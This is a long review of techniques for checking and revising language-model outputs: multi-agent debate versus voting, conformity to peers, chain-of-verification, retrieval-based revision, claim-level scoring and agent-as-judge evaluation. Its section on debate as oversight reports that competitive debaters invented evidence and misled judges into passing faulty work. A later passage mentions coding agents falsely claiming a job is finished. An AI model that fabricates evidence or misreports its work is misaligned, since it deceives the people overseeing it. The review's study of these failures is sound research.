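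The best recent case for debate is GPT-4.1's gain of 8.52 points on the AIME competition problems. Nilayam and colleagues report that 6.66 of those points came in the first exchange and 1.86 over the remaining rounds, which they call "consistent with a majority-voting effect". The scores seem to be averages over individual copies, so any voting must have been informal, with copies switching to the majority's answer. When two of three copies have the right answer and the third adopts it, the average for that problem rises from two thirds to one. The average falls if two copies share a wrong answer and the third gives up the right one, but this should be less common on questions with a thousand possible answers. Informal voting would also explain why most of the gain came at once, because most copies in the minority would have switched after the first exchange.

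### Why the average copy may not improve

Choi and colleagues also give a mathematical argument for expecting little from debate. In their model, each copy gives every possible answer a weight, and it chooses an answer with probability equal to that answer's share of the total weight. After reading a round of answers, the copy adds one to an answer's weight for each copy that gave that answer.

Suppose each of five copies starts with a weight of 3 on the right answer and 2 on a wrong one, so that each is right 60% of the time. In the next round, each copy reads all five answers, including its own. On average three are right and two are wrong, so its expected weights become 6 and 4, and it is still right 60% of the time. In any single debate the copies may drift towards or away from the right answer, but the drifts cancel out on average. Mathematicians call a process with this property a *martingale*.

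The conclusion depends on the assumption that copies count their peers' answers and ignore the arguments. The model therefore excludes the effect that people who favour debate hope for, which is that a correct argument will persuade more often than an incorrect one. The proof shows only that debate needs this effect to raise average accuracy.

Choi and colleagues found that the copies' average accuracy stayed roughly flat from round to round, as their model predicts. The AIME result is an exception, because accuracy rose. Wynn and colleagues found cases where accuracy fell, because more answers changed from right to wrong than from wrong to right.

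To test how much selective persuasion could help, Choi and colleagues used the answer key to freeze a copy's answer as soon as it was correct. Qwen's average after five rounds rose to 82.9%, well above the 76.9% it got from voting without debate. Because this method requires the answer key, they also tried two rules that use the majority answer instead. One made a copy keep its answer if the majority had agreed with it, and the other made copies adopt the majority answer 30% of the time. With two rounds of debate, both rules raised Qwen's average to about 76.3%, which is about three points better than ordinary debate but still slightly below voting without debate.

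### Voting needs a test of sameness

Voting helps when the correct answer tends to get more votes than any other. If five independent copies each have a 60% chance of answering a yes/no question correctly, the majority is right 68% of the time. Voting lowers accuracy if each copy has only a 40% chance, because the majority is then right just 32% of the time. With more than two possible answers, the correct one can win with much less than half of the votes if the wrong votes are split among several answers.

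Choi and colleagues prove that a large enough vote will almost certainly pick the right answer if it is the single most likely one. The guarantee applies once the number of copies exceeds K/Δ², where K is the number of possible answers and Δ is the right answer's lead in probability over its nearest rival. With a lead of 30 percentage points, the guarantee needs 45 copies for four possible answers and more than 11,000 for 1,000 possible answers. This threshold is very cautious, and five copies are often enough in practice. But the guarantee never applies to essays, because every draft counts as a separate answer and gets one vote, so the lead is zero.

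Voting on drafts requires deciding which ones count as the same. The natural test for programs is to run them on the same inputs and group those whose outputs agree, even if their code is very different. This assumes that the inputs would expose any difference that matters, but two sorting programs may agree on a hundred ordinary lists and differ on an empty one. The largest group can also consist of programs that share a bug.

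Prose answers have to be compared by meaning. Choi and colleagues suggest clustering responses, comparing numerical representations of their meaning, or measuring how much their reasoning overlaps. They also mention Levenshtein distance, the minimum number of single-character edits that turn one text into another, which I wouldn't trust here. "The treatment is safe" is two edits away from "The treatment is unsafe" but many edits away from "Patients came to no harm".

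Even a better measure of meaning needs a cut-off for how similar two drafts must be to count as the same answer. Draft A may be close enough to B, and B to C, while A and C are too far apart, so the winner can depend on where the grouping starts. Grouping essays by their conclusion avoids this, but then the vote reflects agreement only on the conclusion, not on the evidence or the writing.

Developers can also replace the vote with a judge, usually another model, that reads the drafts and selects one. This avoids having to test whether drafts give the same answer, but it relies on the judge recognising the best draft, and it discards the information that several copies agreed. Another option is a writer that merges the drafts. This relies on the drafts being compatible, and the merged text may contain claims that none of the copies made.

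Choi and colleagues tested a version of merging in which a central agent combined the copies' responses into an updated one in each round. After two rounds, this did worse than a single copy on GSM8K, at 73.0% against 87.1% for Qwen and 64.0% against 73.9% for Llama. On CommonSenseQA it did better than a single copy with both models. Merging isn't always harmful, but its failure on GSM8K is a reason for caution with long reports, where a bad merge would be much harder to notice than a wrong number.

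Models can still vote if they debate a verdict on a text instead of the text itself. *Literature Review Of Multi-Agent Debate For Problem-Solving* (2025) describes earlier systems that take a majority vote on responses to open-ended questions and average the scores when the task calls for a number. Another system it covers weights each vote by the model's stated confidence, which worked slightly better than equal votes once the researchers had adjusted the confidence figures to be more realistic. With any of these methods, a majority of models can still be wrong about which essay is better.

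Researchers have rarely compared these options. Motger, Oriol and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies*, reviewed 141 studies and found that most designs settle debates by voting, which they attribute to convention rather than systematic comparison. The studies most often applied debate to general knowledge and reasoning, though a large share applied it to mathematics and science.

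### Debate on summaries, code and translation

Choi and colleagues ran one test where no simple vote was possible. Copies of Qwen2.5-7B summarised news articles, read each other's summaries and revised their own. The researchers scored the summaries with ROUGE, which measures how many words or word sequences a summary shares with a human-written reference. ROUGE-1, which counts single words, was 0.276 for the best single copy and 0.269, 0.277 and 0.283 after one, two and three rounds of debate. ROUGE-L, which is based on longer sequences of words in the same order, was 0.187 for the best single copy and 0.181, 0.187 and 0.185 after the same rounds.

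Choi and colleagues take these flat scores as a sign that their findings may extend to open-ended tasks, but the evidence is weak. They reported the score of the best-performing copy in each round, and a user without a reference summary wouldn't know which copy that was. They also had no vote to compare with debate, so the test can't show that voting accounts for most of the gains from debate. And ROUGE scores would barely change after some of the most important corrections to a summary, such as fixing a date or removing an invented quotation. The result suggests only that debate didn't make the summaries much more or less like the references.

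One of the paper's seven main benchmarks asks which of two chatbot replies people preferred. This question also lacks a clear right answer, although a script can mark the responses. Two rounds of debate scored slightly higher than voting with both models, but every method scored between 44% and 54%, about what guessing would achieve. Neither debate nor voting can do much when the copies' initial answers are little better than guesses.

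In *Is Multi-Agent Debate (MAD) the Silver Bullet?*, Chun, Chen and colleagues (2025) applied debate to two software engineering tasks, code summarisation (describing a program in ordinary language) and code translation (rewriting it in another programming language). Neither task has a single right output. A script could run translations and group those that behave identically, even if they share no lines, but accurate descriptions of a program can only be grouped by meaning.

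Debate may also fail differently when answers cannot be counted. In multiple-choice debates, agents can give up a right answer because the others disagree. But if two agents describe a program differently and both descriptions are acceptable, neither has a reason to give way, and more discussion may just produce more versions.

Translation raises the same difficulty, since a sentence can have many good translations. A plain vote over whole sentences would rarely find a winner, so a system has to select one translation or merge several. Shen, Naradowsky and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Debate for Machine Translation*, chose English–Japanese translation as a case study because debate had done well on objective tasks but had received little attention in translation.

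### How easily peers change a model's answer

Debate can beat a vote only if the group sometimes settles on a right answer that most copies missed at first. A lone copy with the right answer would have to keep it and persuade the others. Wynn and colleagues found that copies were most likely to abandon a right answer when no other copy agreed with them. Telling the models that they would earn a payoff for correct answers did not significantly reduce how often they abandoned right answers, and in many cases they did so more often.

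Qu, Fu and Hu (2026) studied this pressure in a more controlled way in *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*. They gave four open models 2,500 multiple-choice questions. After each answer, they showed the model short messages from six simulated peers, such as "I go with (B)", and had it answer again. All six peers gave the right answer in one condition and the same wrong answer in another. In a third, mixed condition, three peers gave the right answer and the other three each gave a different wrong one.

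| Model | Right answers lost: mixed peers | Right answers lost: all peers wrong | Wrong answers fixed: mixed peers | Wrong answers fixed: all peers right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.1% | 95.5% | 55.6% | 98.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 51.7% | 61.3% | 24.4% | 39.9% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 10.5% | 18.4% | 3.2% | 5.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17.8% | 79.6% | 44.0% | 59.0% |
| All four | 15.6% | 62.9% | 32.7% | 51.5% |

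Compared with mixed answers from peers, unanimous wrong answers made models 47.3 points more likely to abandon a right answer, while unanimous right answers made them only 18.8 points more likely to correct a wrong one. Qu and colleagues conclude that models are much easier to mislead than to correct.

The mixed condition, used as the starting point, already favored the right answer, which had three votes while no wrong answer had more than one. A model that followed the most common answer was therefore already keeping its right answers and fixing its wrong ones, which left more room for harm to rise than for repair. Qwen is the clearest case. It followed unanimous peers almost every time, whether they were right or wrong, but the increases from the mixed condition make it look far easier to mislead than to correct.

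In the two unanimous conditions, models lost 62.9% of their right answers and fixed 51.5% of their wrong ones. The gap is smaller, but three of the four models still lost a larger share than they fixed. Qu and colleagues point out that the questions a model got wrong at first were probably harder, and that peers who offer only a letter give it nothing to help solve them. Peers who showed their working might correct more mistakes, though they might also mislead more if the working were wrong but convincing.

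These percentages don't predict whether a real debate would help, because peers won't be unanimously right and unanimously wrong equally often. If most copies are usually right, conformity will mostly move the others towards the right answer. Conformity is most dangerous on questions that most copies get wrong, and a vote would fail on those too.

Labels such as "team leader" had a smaller effect than agreement among peers. Giving such a label to one peer in the mixed group raised the loss of right answers from 15.6% to 20.6%. Asking the models to reason step by step reduced harm only when all the peers were wrong. Asking them to reflect before answering made them less likely to change their answers, which protects right answers but leaves some wrong ones uncorrected.

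Conformity is harder to detect in open-ended work. Qu and colleagues mention earlier research in which agents in open-ended debates drifted towards the position with the most supporters. If the agents were writing essays, their drafts could converge on one conclusion while still differing in wording and evidence. A reader who saw only the final drafts might think the agents had reached that conclusion independently, when the others had adopted it from one agent's early draft.

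### Debate as a method of oversight

The word "debate" also refers to an older method with a different purpose. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed it in *AI safety via debate* (2018) as a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. Two models argue for opposing answers in front of a judge, who may be a person or a weaker model. The debaters don't have to agree, and no one counts votes. Irving, Christiano and Amodei hoped that a debater could expose a false claim that the judge would have missed alone.

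*When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2025) cites two experiments from 2024 in support of this idea. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan and colleagues) found that models tend to be more persuasive when they argue for the correct answer. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton and colleagues) found that debate can help a weak judge tell whether stronger models are right. In this design, the debaters defend opposing answers, and researchers can measure the judge's accuracy because they already know which answer is correct.

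Chen and colleagues tested debate on a task closer to checking open-ended work, in which a judge decided whether a model's response contained a mistake. In one set, each response was a newly written mathematics problem that had to meet a list of requirements. Many different problems could meet them, but the judge's verdict was still yes or no, and the researchers had a label for each response.

One study compared three kinds of debate across six pairs of models. In competitive debate, the two models defended opposite verdicts. In consensus debate, they tried to agree. In collaborative debate, which the researchers designed, the models supplied missing evidence, backed their claims with exact quotations and conceded good points. Competitive debate scored 14 to 45 points below the stronger model working alone in four of the six pairs. On average, consensus debate also scored below the stronger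 model, and only collaborative debate scored above it. The two models in a pair often made different mistakes, so a judge that always sided with whichever one was right would have removed between 18% and 77% of the stronger model's errors.

The transcripts offer some explanation. Competitive debaters often invented evidence or misread the requirements in their own favour, and stated their claims too confidently. Consensus debaters tended to repeat each other.

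The size of the competitive losses depends partly on the scoring. Chen and colleagues used F2, which combines precision (the share of flagged responses that really contain a mistake) with recall (the share of mistakes that the judge flags) and gives recall more weight. If half of the responses contained mistakes, a judge that flagged every response would score 83%. Competitive debate persuaded the judge that faulty responses were fine, which sharply reduced recall and therefore F2. That is a serious failure for a system meant to catch errors, but a score that weighted precision and recall equally might have shown a smaller gap.

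The experiment also did not test whether a weaker judge can supervise stronger models, because one of the two debaters served as the judge in protocols that needed one.

Chen and colleagues also present a proof that ranks collaborative debate above competitive debate. They observe that a debater who only wants to win may send messages that carry no information about the truth, which an ideal judge would ignore and gain nothing from. Competition therefore doesn't guarantee honesty. But the ranking follows largely from how they set up the comparison, because they compare the worst stable outcome of competitive debate with the best stable outcome of the other two. They accept that competitive debate can also reach an informative outcome, as the 2024 experiments suggest it sometimes does.

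An essay has no opposing answer for a second debater to defend. To use this kind of debate, someone would first have to identify claims about the essay that two sides can dispute, such as that a paragraph misstates its source. The judge could then rule on each claim, but someone would still have to correct any paragraph found to be wrong.

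## Checking claims with verification questions and retrieved evidence

Most essays contain individual claims, such as those about dates, names and causes, that a system can check one at a time, even though no script can mark the whole essay right or wrong. Chain-of-verification and retrieval-augmented critique both work this way, which gives the model a narrower task than asking it to "find problems".

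### Chain-of-verification

ChatGPT once gave a list of politicians born in New York City that included Hillary Clinton and Michael Bloomberg. Separate questions about where each of them was born got the correct answers, Chicago and Boston. Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues (2023), in *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models*, built a procedure around this gap between what a model writes in a long answer and what it can recall about a single fact:

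1. The model drafts an answer.
2. It reads the draft and writes questions that test the claims in it. If the draft dates the Mexican–American War to 1846–1848, the question might be when the war started and ended.
3. It answers those questions.
4. It rewrites the draft in light of the answers.

None of these steps uses outside information. The answers to the verification questions may add facts that the model learned in training but didn't use in the draft. Chain-of-verification is therefore a form of intrinsic self-correction, and it can't repair an error about something the model never learned.

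A model that can see its draft while answering verification questions tends to repeat it, so the draft's errors can reappear in the answers. Dhuliawala and colleagues compared several ways to prevent this. In the "joint" version, a single prompt produces the questions and answers with the draft in view. In the "two-step" version, the model answers the questions in a new prompt that contains nothing else. In the "factored" version, each question gets its own prompt, so the answers can't influence one another either. A final version adds a step in which the model checks whether each answer conflicts with the draft.

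They tested these versions on Llama 65B, an open model from Meta that was strong in 2023 but is now long outdated. On 56 questions such as "Who are some politicians who were born in Boston?", only 17% of the names it listed without verification were correct. Joint verification raised this to 29% and the two-step version to 36%. By contrast, the model correctly answered about 70% of separate questions about each name.

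The lists also got shorter, from an average of 3.5 names to 1.1. Over the 56 questions, the two-step version removed about 127 wrong names and 12 right ones. Those 12 were more than a third of the right names the model had, though Dhuliawala and colleagues call the loss "relatively small".

They also had the model write biographies and scored them with FActScore, a method that Sewon Min and colleagues published in 2023. It splits a text into short factual statements and uses a language model with access to retrieved passages to check whether each one is supported. The score is the percentage of supported statements.

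| Biographies by | FActScore | Facts | Supported | Unsupported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 65B alone | 55.9 | 16.6 | 9.3 | 7.3 |
| with joint verification | 60.8 | 12.8 | 7.8 | 5.0 |
| with factored verification | 63.7 | 11.7 | 7.5 | 4.2 |
| with factored verification and cross-check | 71.4 | 12.3 | 8.8 | 3.5 |
| ChatGPT | 58.7 | 34.7 | 20.4 | 14.3 |
| PerplexityAI (uses web search) | 61.6 | 40.8 | 25.1 | 15.7 |

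The last two columns are approximate because they multiply the average score by the average number of facts. With the cross-check, the biographies had about half as many unsupported facts and only 5% fewer supported ones, which is a good trade. But no version increased the number of supported facts, so the higher scores came from leaving facts out.

Shortening a text doesn't necessarily raise its score much. When Dhuliawala and colleagues cut another model's biographies to ten sentences, that model's score rose only from 41.3 to 42.7. Llama's result also depended on what it left out, and its omissions were mostly good ones.

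FActScore makes the result look better than it is in one respect. Llama with the cross-check outscored ChatGPT and PerplexityAI, but its biographies contained only about nine supported facts each, compared with 20 for ChatGPT and 25 for PerplexityAI. Someone who wanted to learn about the person might well prefer the longer biographies despite their errors.

Chain-of-verification can recover answers the model missed as well as delete wrong ones, at least when the answers are short. In the one test that showed this, on 418 questions with several short answers each, factored verification raised the share of the model's answers that were correct from 40% to 50% and the share of expected answers it found from 38% to 46%.

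### Searching for evidence

RARR (Gao, Dai and colleagues, 2022) follows similar steps but looks for the answers on the web. It is the early retrieval-augmented system that Kamoi and colleagues criticised for searching only when it revises. In one of the examples the model is given to imitate, a draft claims that a sleeper's nose switches nostrils about every 45 minutes. The system turns the draft into questions, including how often the nostrils switch, then searches Google for each question and keeps the most relevant four-sentence passage. In response to a first prompt, the model checks whether the passage and the draft imply the same answer. They don't, because the passage gives the interval as about two hours. In response to a second prompt, the model changes "45 minutes" to "2 hours" and leaves the rest of the draft alone.

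Only the search adds new information. The questions come from the draft, the comparison adds no facts, and the edit should add only what the retrieved passage contains. To keep edits small, the software rejects any that change more than 50 characters or half of the text.

Gao and colleagues measured both how much of the revised text the evidence supported and how much of the original text it kept. When PaLM, a Google model, wrote answers to factual questions, RARR raised the share of fully supported sentences from 35.4% to 43.4%, and 90% of the revised texts kept the original's intent completely. An older editing system, EFEC, scored higher on support, at 48.3%, but only 16% of its revisions kept the intent completely. It often cut a passage down to a single sentence, which is easier to support than several.

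Even after RARR's revisions, most sentences lacked full support. Full support did not require rewriting the drafts from scratch, since Gao and colleagues edited 30 drafts by hand until the evidence supported everything and still preserved 88% of the original by their measure.

Gou, Shao and colleagues (2023), in *CRITIC*, put a written criticism between the search and the revision. The model writes a search query, reads up to 400 characters from the top result, and can search again. It then criticises the plausibility and truth of its answer and writes a new one. The cycle runs up to three times and stops early if the answer stays the same twice in a row. These were ChatGPT's scores on 500 questions from each of three sets of short factual questions:

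| | AmbigNQ | TriviaQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| First answer | 51.8% | 72.9% | 32.7% |
| Revised without search | 55.2% | 73.5% | 33.1% |
| Revised with search | 62.0% | 75.1% | 40.3% |
| Revised with search, wrong answers only | 69.6% | 80.9% | 44.3% |

In the second row, the model followed the same instructions but made up the "evidence" from memory. The gains were small compared with those in the third row, which suggests that most of the improvement there came from the search results. On AmbigNQ, for example, revision added 10.2 points with search and 3.4 without it.

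Gou and colleagues also tested searching during the first answer instead of afterward, using ReAct, a method in which the model alternates between reasoning and searching as it writes. On HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts, ReAct scored 39.1%, almost as high as revision with search. On AmbigNQ it scored 52.0% and on TriviaQA only 63.7%, well below revision. A vote over ten answers written without search scored 75.4% on TriviaQA, slightly better than revision.

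The last row of the table shows results when the answer key is used to protect right answers from revision. If the model corrected the same wrong answers in both settings, the gap between the last two rows shows how many right answers it made wrong. On AmbigNQ the gap is 7.6 points, or about 15% of the answers that were right at first, so the model evidently abandoned some right answers even with search results.

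### How a check can spoil a true claim

Some checks fail because the verification question repeats the draft's error and the model agrees with it. For example, a model that has written that Hillary Clinton was born in New York may say yes when asked "Was Hillary Clinton born in New York?" Dhuliawala and colleagues found that ChatGPT tended to agree with claims phrased as yes/no questions, whether or not they were true. On lists drawn from Wikipedia categories, factored verification had 22% precision with open questions and 19% with yes/no questions. *Reducing Hallucinations in Large Language Models Through Integrated Self-Verification and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) warns that chain-of-verification without outside data may confirm wrong answers, especially in specialised fields such as engineering.

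Search queries can have the same problem. One draft in the RARR experiments claimed that California produces the most peaches. When Gao and colleagues used that sentence as the query, the search returned an article making the same claim. When they used the question "Which state produces the most peaches?", it returned a newer article reporting that South Carolina had overtaken California. The combined score for support and preservation was nearly the same for the two kinds of query, 67.8 and 68.1, because a claim that matches an outdated article still counts as supported. Gao and colleagues stress that support from a source doesn't make a claim correct.

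A verification question can also fail to test the claim it was written for. Dhuliawala and colleagues illustrate their cross-check with a draft saying that the Mexican–American War followed the American annexation of Texas in 1845. The verification question is when Texas seceded from Mexico, the model's answer is 1836, and the cross-check is supposed to flag this as inconsistent with the draft. Both dates are correct because secession and annexation were separate events, so a revision based on this check would make a true sentence worse.

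Evidence that looks relevant can be just as misleading. One statement correctly gave NBC as the network that aired the series *In the Heat of the Night*, but RARR changed it to MeTV because it had found a page advertising reruns there. *Return or Revise?* (Kashani Motlagh, Gwinnup and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a model misreading correct evidence. The draft and the retrieved passage both correctly named Anne Boleyn as Henry VIII's second wife, but the model changed the answer to Anne of Cleves, whose name appeared later in the passage.

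Such errors are more common when the search finds nothing useful. In the experiments by Kashani Motlagh and colleagues, revision made about 6% to 7% of correct drafts wrong overall. When none of the five retrieved passages contained an accepted answer, that rate rose to 16.5% with one search method and 21.1% with another. The method with the 21.1% rate also led to the most corrections overall, so a better search engine doesn't necessarily protect correct answers.

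In longer texts, an accurate correction can leave conclusions that relied on the error unchanged. For example, one draft contained the argument that Homer Simpson has five fingers on each hand and so needs only one hand to count to five. RARR changed the number of fingers to four but kept the conclusion. Gao and colleagues found that RARR's revisions lowered the accuracy of yes/no answers drawn from such chains of reasoning by up to 2.6%, but raised the accuracy of short factual answers by roughly 5%.

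Often the search finds no evidence either way. RARR usually leaves such claims in place, which preserves true claims but also keeps invented ones. Other systems treat missing evidence as a fault in the claim. *EAVer* (2026) instructs its checking model to count a claim as unsupported if the evidence doesn't confirm a specific date, number, name or causal link. A reviser that deletes every unsupported claim will then delete true statements for which the search missed the evidence.

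### Correction and corruption rates

In *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?*, Tie, Yuan and colleagues (2025) measured how often these failures outweigh the repairs. Their benchmark, CorrectBench, covers many revision methods and several kinds of question. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet use chain-of-verification and RARR to revise right and wrong answers to questions from three sets: GPQA (graduate-level science), AQUA (which they class as mathematics) and HotpotQA. The table also gives the break-even baseline, c/(c + γ), above which revision lowers accuracy.

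| Method and benchmark | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers spoiled | Break-even baseline | Claude's own starting accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain-of-verification, GPQA | 31.6% | 8.1% | 79.6% | 32.3% |
| Chain-of-verification, AQUA | 36.0% | 8.0% | 81.8% | 81.3% |
| Chain-of-verification, HotpotQA | 52.1% | 6.7% | 88.6% | 88.3% |
| Chain-of-verification, overall | 40.8% | 7.5% | 84.5% | |
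| RARR, GPQA | 30.7% | 5.5% | 84.8% | 32.3% |
| RARR, AQUA | 49.3% | 4.3% | 92.0% | 81.3% |
| RARR, HotpotQA | 51.3% | 4.5% | 91.9% | 88.3% |
| RARR, overall | 47.1% | 4.5% | 91.3% | |

Tie and colleagues conclude that both methods correct many wrong answers with few misjudgments. The rates support this, but the benefit still depends on the starting accuracy. On AQUA and HotpotQA, Claude's own accuracy was almost exactly at the level where chain-of-verification breaks even. If the rates in the table applied to Claude's own answers, chain-of-verification would add about 0.2 points on each benchmark, while RARR would add 5.7 points on AQUA and 2.0 on HotpotQA. A model that started at 95% would lose accuracy with either method.

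The rates might not apply to Claude's own answers, because the answers it revised seem to have come from several models, and Claude may correct other models' mistakes more easily than its own. The test of chain-of-verification may also have left out the method's most useful feature, which is that the model answers the verification questions without seeing its draft. In a comparison on another benchmark, Tie and colleagues list a single model call for the whole procedure, so the draft was probably in view.

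On GPQA, the same rates imply a gain of about 19 points for Claude with either method, but the starting scores there are suspiciously low. Three of the 11 models scored below 10%, while guessing among four options would give 25%. Some models may have failed to produce a readable choice, and a second attempt could have fixed that without improving their scientific reasoning.

CorrectBench shows that methods designed for factual claims can have fairly low corruption rates. However, it tests these new protocols on questions with short answers and an answer key, much like the tasks in earlier studies of self-correction. It therefore covers only part of what a developer would need to know.

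The study by Kashani Motlagh and colleagues also used short answers, but it was far larger, with 25,870 factual questions. Llama-3.1-8B answered from memory, then revised its answer after reading five retrieved passages. Accuracy started at 47.4% and rose by 6.3 to 10.4 points, depending on the search method. Revision corrected 18% to 26% of wrong answers and made 6.4% to 7.0% of right ones wrong. At those rates, revision would stop helping this smaller model once its starting accuracy reached 73% to 80%, a lower break-even point than in CorrectBench.

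Kashani Motlagh and colleagues also had the model answer afresh from the retrieved passages without seeing its draft, a comparison missing from the early work on RARR. A trained selector that chose between the draft and this fresh answer did better than one that chose between the draft and its revision, by about two points for Llama and four for OLMo, another open model. Adding the revision as a third option brought no significant gain. On short questions, much of the benefit of retrieval-augmented critique may come from reading the passages rather than from revising the draft.

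### Scoring a text claim by claim

Long texts need a different measure from the share of answers that are right. Most automatic scorers split the text into claims, look for evidence on each one, and report the share that the evidence supports, which is the text's *precision*. According to *ElementCheck* (2026), the scorer SAFE runs web searches for every fact, while VeriScore first picks out the claims that can be verified. *Coverage*, or recall, is the share of expected facts that the text contains. It is harder to measure because someone has to decide which facts a good answer should include.

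Suppose a model writes a paragraph about an imaginary lighthouse. The paragraph contains ten claims, seven true and three false, and a reviser searches for evidence on each one.

| Claim in the draft | True? | What the check finds | After revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| It stands on the north coast | Yes | Confirmation | Kept |
| It is 31 metres tall | Yes | Confirmation | Kept |
| Its first lamp burned paraffin | Yes | Confirmation | Kept |
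| It became automatic in 1988 | Yes | Confirmation | Kept |
| It opened in 1871 | No | A page giving 1874, the true date | Changed to 1874 |
| Anna Reid designed it | No | A page that repeats the mistake | Kept, still false |
| It is the oldest on the coast | No | Nothing | Deleted |
| A storm wrecked its boathouse in 1902 | Yes | Nothing | Deleted |
| Its light reaches 18 nautical miles | Yes | A page about another lighthouse, giving 12 | Changed to 12, now false |
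| It opens every day in summer | Yes | A page saying it opens in summer | "Every day" removed |

The revised paragraph has eight claims, six of them true, so precision rises from 70% to 75%. But it has one fewer true claim than before, and one of the remaining six is vaguer. A reviser that kept only the first four claims would score 100% despite discarding three of the seven true ones.

Two rates are no longer enough to describe the effect of revision, because a true claim can stay true, become false, lose detail or disappear, and a false one can become true, stay false or disappear. The break-even formula assumes that every question still has an answer after revision, so it doesn't work when claims disappear.

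Deletion has no break-even baseline at all if precision is the only measure. Suppose a draft has T true claims and F false ones, and the reviser deletes a share a of the true claims and a share b of the false ones. The ratio of true to false claims changes from T/F to

(T/F) × (1 − a)/(1 − b).

This ratio rises whenever b is greater than a, however good the draft was. On mathematics questions, the damage a careless reviser does to a strong model's answers shows up as a lower score. A reviser that deletes claims can damage a strong draft just as much while the draft's precision keeps rising.

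### Repairs to longer answers

*Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Mulakkayala, van Stein and Plaat, 2026) measured these losses on summaries, descriptions of data and answers to questions. Human annotators had already marked which words in each response the source text did not support. A trained detector selected 916 of 2,700 responses as probably faulty. A checking model examined every claim in those responses, and the researchers tried three repairs for the claims it flagged: deleting them, replacing them with text from the source, and rewriting them.

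Of the 7,926 claims, 6,921 could be matched to the human annotations. The checking model flagged 1,035 of the 1,206 unsupported claims (86%) and 1,549 of the 5,715 supported ones (27%). Deleting every flagged claim would raise the share of supported claims from 82.6% to 96.1%, but it would remove about three supported claims for every two unsupported ones.

Deleting flagged claims from a better draft would remove more supported claims for each unsupported one, but precision would still rise. If 95 of 100 claims were supported and the checking model flagged the same proportions of each kind, deletion would remove about 26 supported claims and four unsupported ones, or about six good claims for each bad one. Precision would rise from 95% to 99%. The checking model might make fewer false alarms on a better draft, but it would need to make far fewer for deletion to be worthwhile.

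Rewriting kept 80.1% of the text, compared with 64.3% for deletion. It could keep the supported part of a claim, as when the source supported the statement that a woman might face 15 years in prison but not that she was arrested on March 26. The rewriting procedure still deleted 1,642 of the 3,014 claims it tried to repair, because neither a rewrite nor a passage from the source passed its final check.

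Retained text isn't always useful. One answer described a restaurant's ambiance as classy and casual, and the replacement procedure substituted a source sentence about the restaurant's overwhelming menu. The new sentence was supported and counted as retained content, but it didn't describe the ambiance.

The detector selected 916 answers for repair, including 176 in which human annotators had found no fault. The repair procedures edited 83.5% of those 176, or about 147 answers. The detector had passed over another 1,581 clean answers, so the whole system edited about 8% of the 1,757 clean answers. Some of these edits may have removed faults that the annotators missed, so 8% is an upper limit on the rate of unnecessary editing. It does not measure how often the edits introduced errors.

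Three language models judged whether the repaired answers still contained unsupported content. All three ranked deletion as the most effective repair and rewriting as the least, but their estimates of the improvement varied widely. Deletion reduced the share of answers with unsupported content by 39 percentage points according to one judge and by four according to another. Before any repair, the judges found faults in 74% to 98% of the answers that humans had marked clean. Their shared ranking is more believable than any of their percentages, but it doesn't show which version readers would find more helpful.

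*Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) checked medical answers against European cardiology guidelines, and its results show the damage from rewriting more clearly. In an audit of 160 cases, 59 were real errors. Revision cleanly corrected 38 of these (64%), narrowed eight to weaker claims, and introduced new harm in four. Most of the rest stayed unresolved.

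Most of the cases in the audit were not real errors, and revision made some of these claims worse. In 15 of them, the checking model rejected a correct claim and the reviser turned it into an error. In 11 others, the claim was medically defensible but absent from the guidelines, and the reviser kept weakening it until the checking model accepted it. The weakened claims were safe but less informative.

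The checking model rated at least 96% of the final answers free of faults, partly because the reviser had kept changing the answers until they passed that same model's check. The paper estimates that revision cut the false claims reaching users by about a factor of ten, starting from 284. That is consistent with the 26 original errors left unresolved, but the final answers contained 49 genuine errors in all, about a sixth of the starting number, including 17 that corrections had introduced.

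The trade-off between precision and coverage also appears in research writing. *On-Device Deep Research at 4B* (2026) tested three ways of repairing short research briefs. All three made the briefs more faithful to their sources but reduced citation recall, and none provided more trustworthy coverage than an unrepaired brief written from retrieved sources.

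## Agents as judges in a revision loop

To check whether a program saves its results in the right folder, a judge has to look in the folder, because a retrieved passage can't show this. An *agent as judge* has the tools to look. An ordinary model judge only reads what it receives, which may include a coding agent's mistaken claim that it has finished the job.

### Judging software on DevAI

Zhuge, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Agent-as-a-Judge*, tried the method on DevAI, their set of 55 small AI development tasks with 365 requirements in total. One task asks for a script that hides words in images. The script must be in a particular file, the images must have 1080p resolution, and some of them must contain the word "FUTURE". Three coding systems (MetaGPT, GPT-Pilot and OpenHands) attempted every task using GPT-4o, with a limit of 30 minutes per task.

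The judge takes one requirement at a time. It maps the project's files, finds and reads the relevant ones, looks up parts of the coding system's log if available, and decides whether the work meets the requirement. On OpenHands' work, a version that only asked a model for a verdict agreed with human experts 65% of the time. Agreement rose to 76% when the judge had the file map, 82% when it could also read files, and 90% when it could also locate the relevant ones. Zhuge and colleagues also tried giving the judge a memory of its earlier verdicts, but they dropped it because one wrong verdict could lead to others. A judge that assesses several drafts of the same work might have the same problem.

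The human standard took more effort. Three experts marked the work separately, and pairs of them disagreed on roughly 10% to 30% of the requirements. Sometimes an expert had missed a bug, and sometimes two experts had read an ambiguous requirement differently. They then debated until they agreed on every verdict. This is how often each kind of judge matched that consensus when the automatic judges had no logs:

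| | MetaGPT | GPT-Pilot | OpenHands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model judge that only reads | 84.2% | 65.3% | 60.4% |
| Agent judge | 88.5% | 83.9% | 90.4% |
| Average expert | 89.3% | 84.9% | 85.7% |
| Majority of the three experts | 95.1% | 94.0% | 94.3% |

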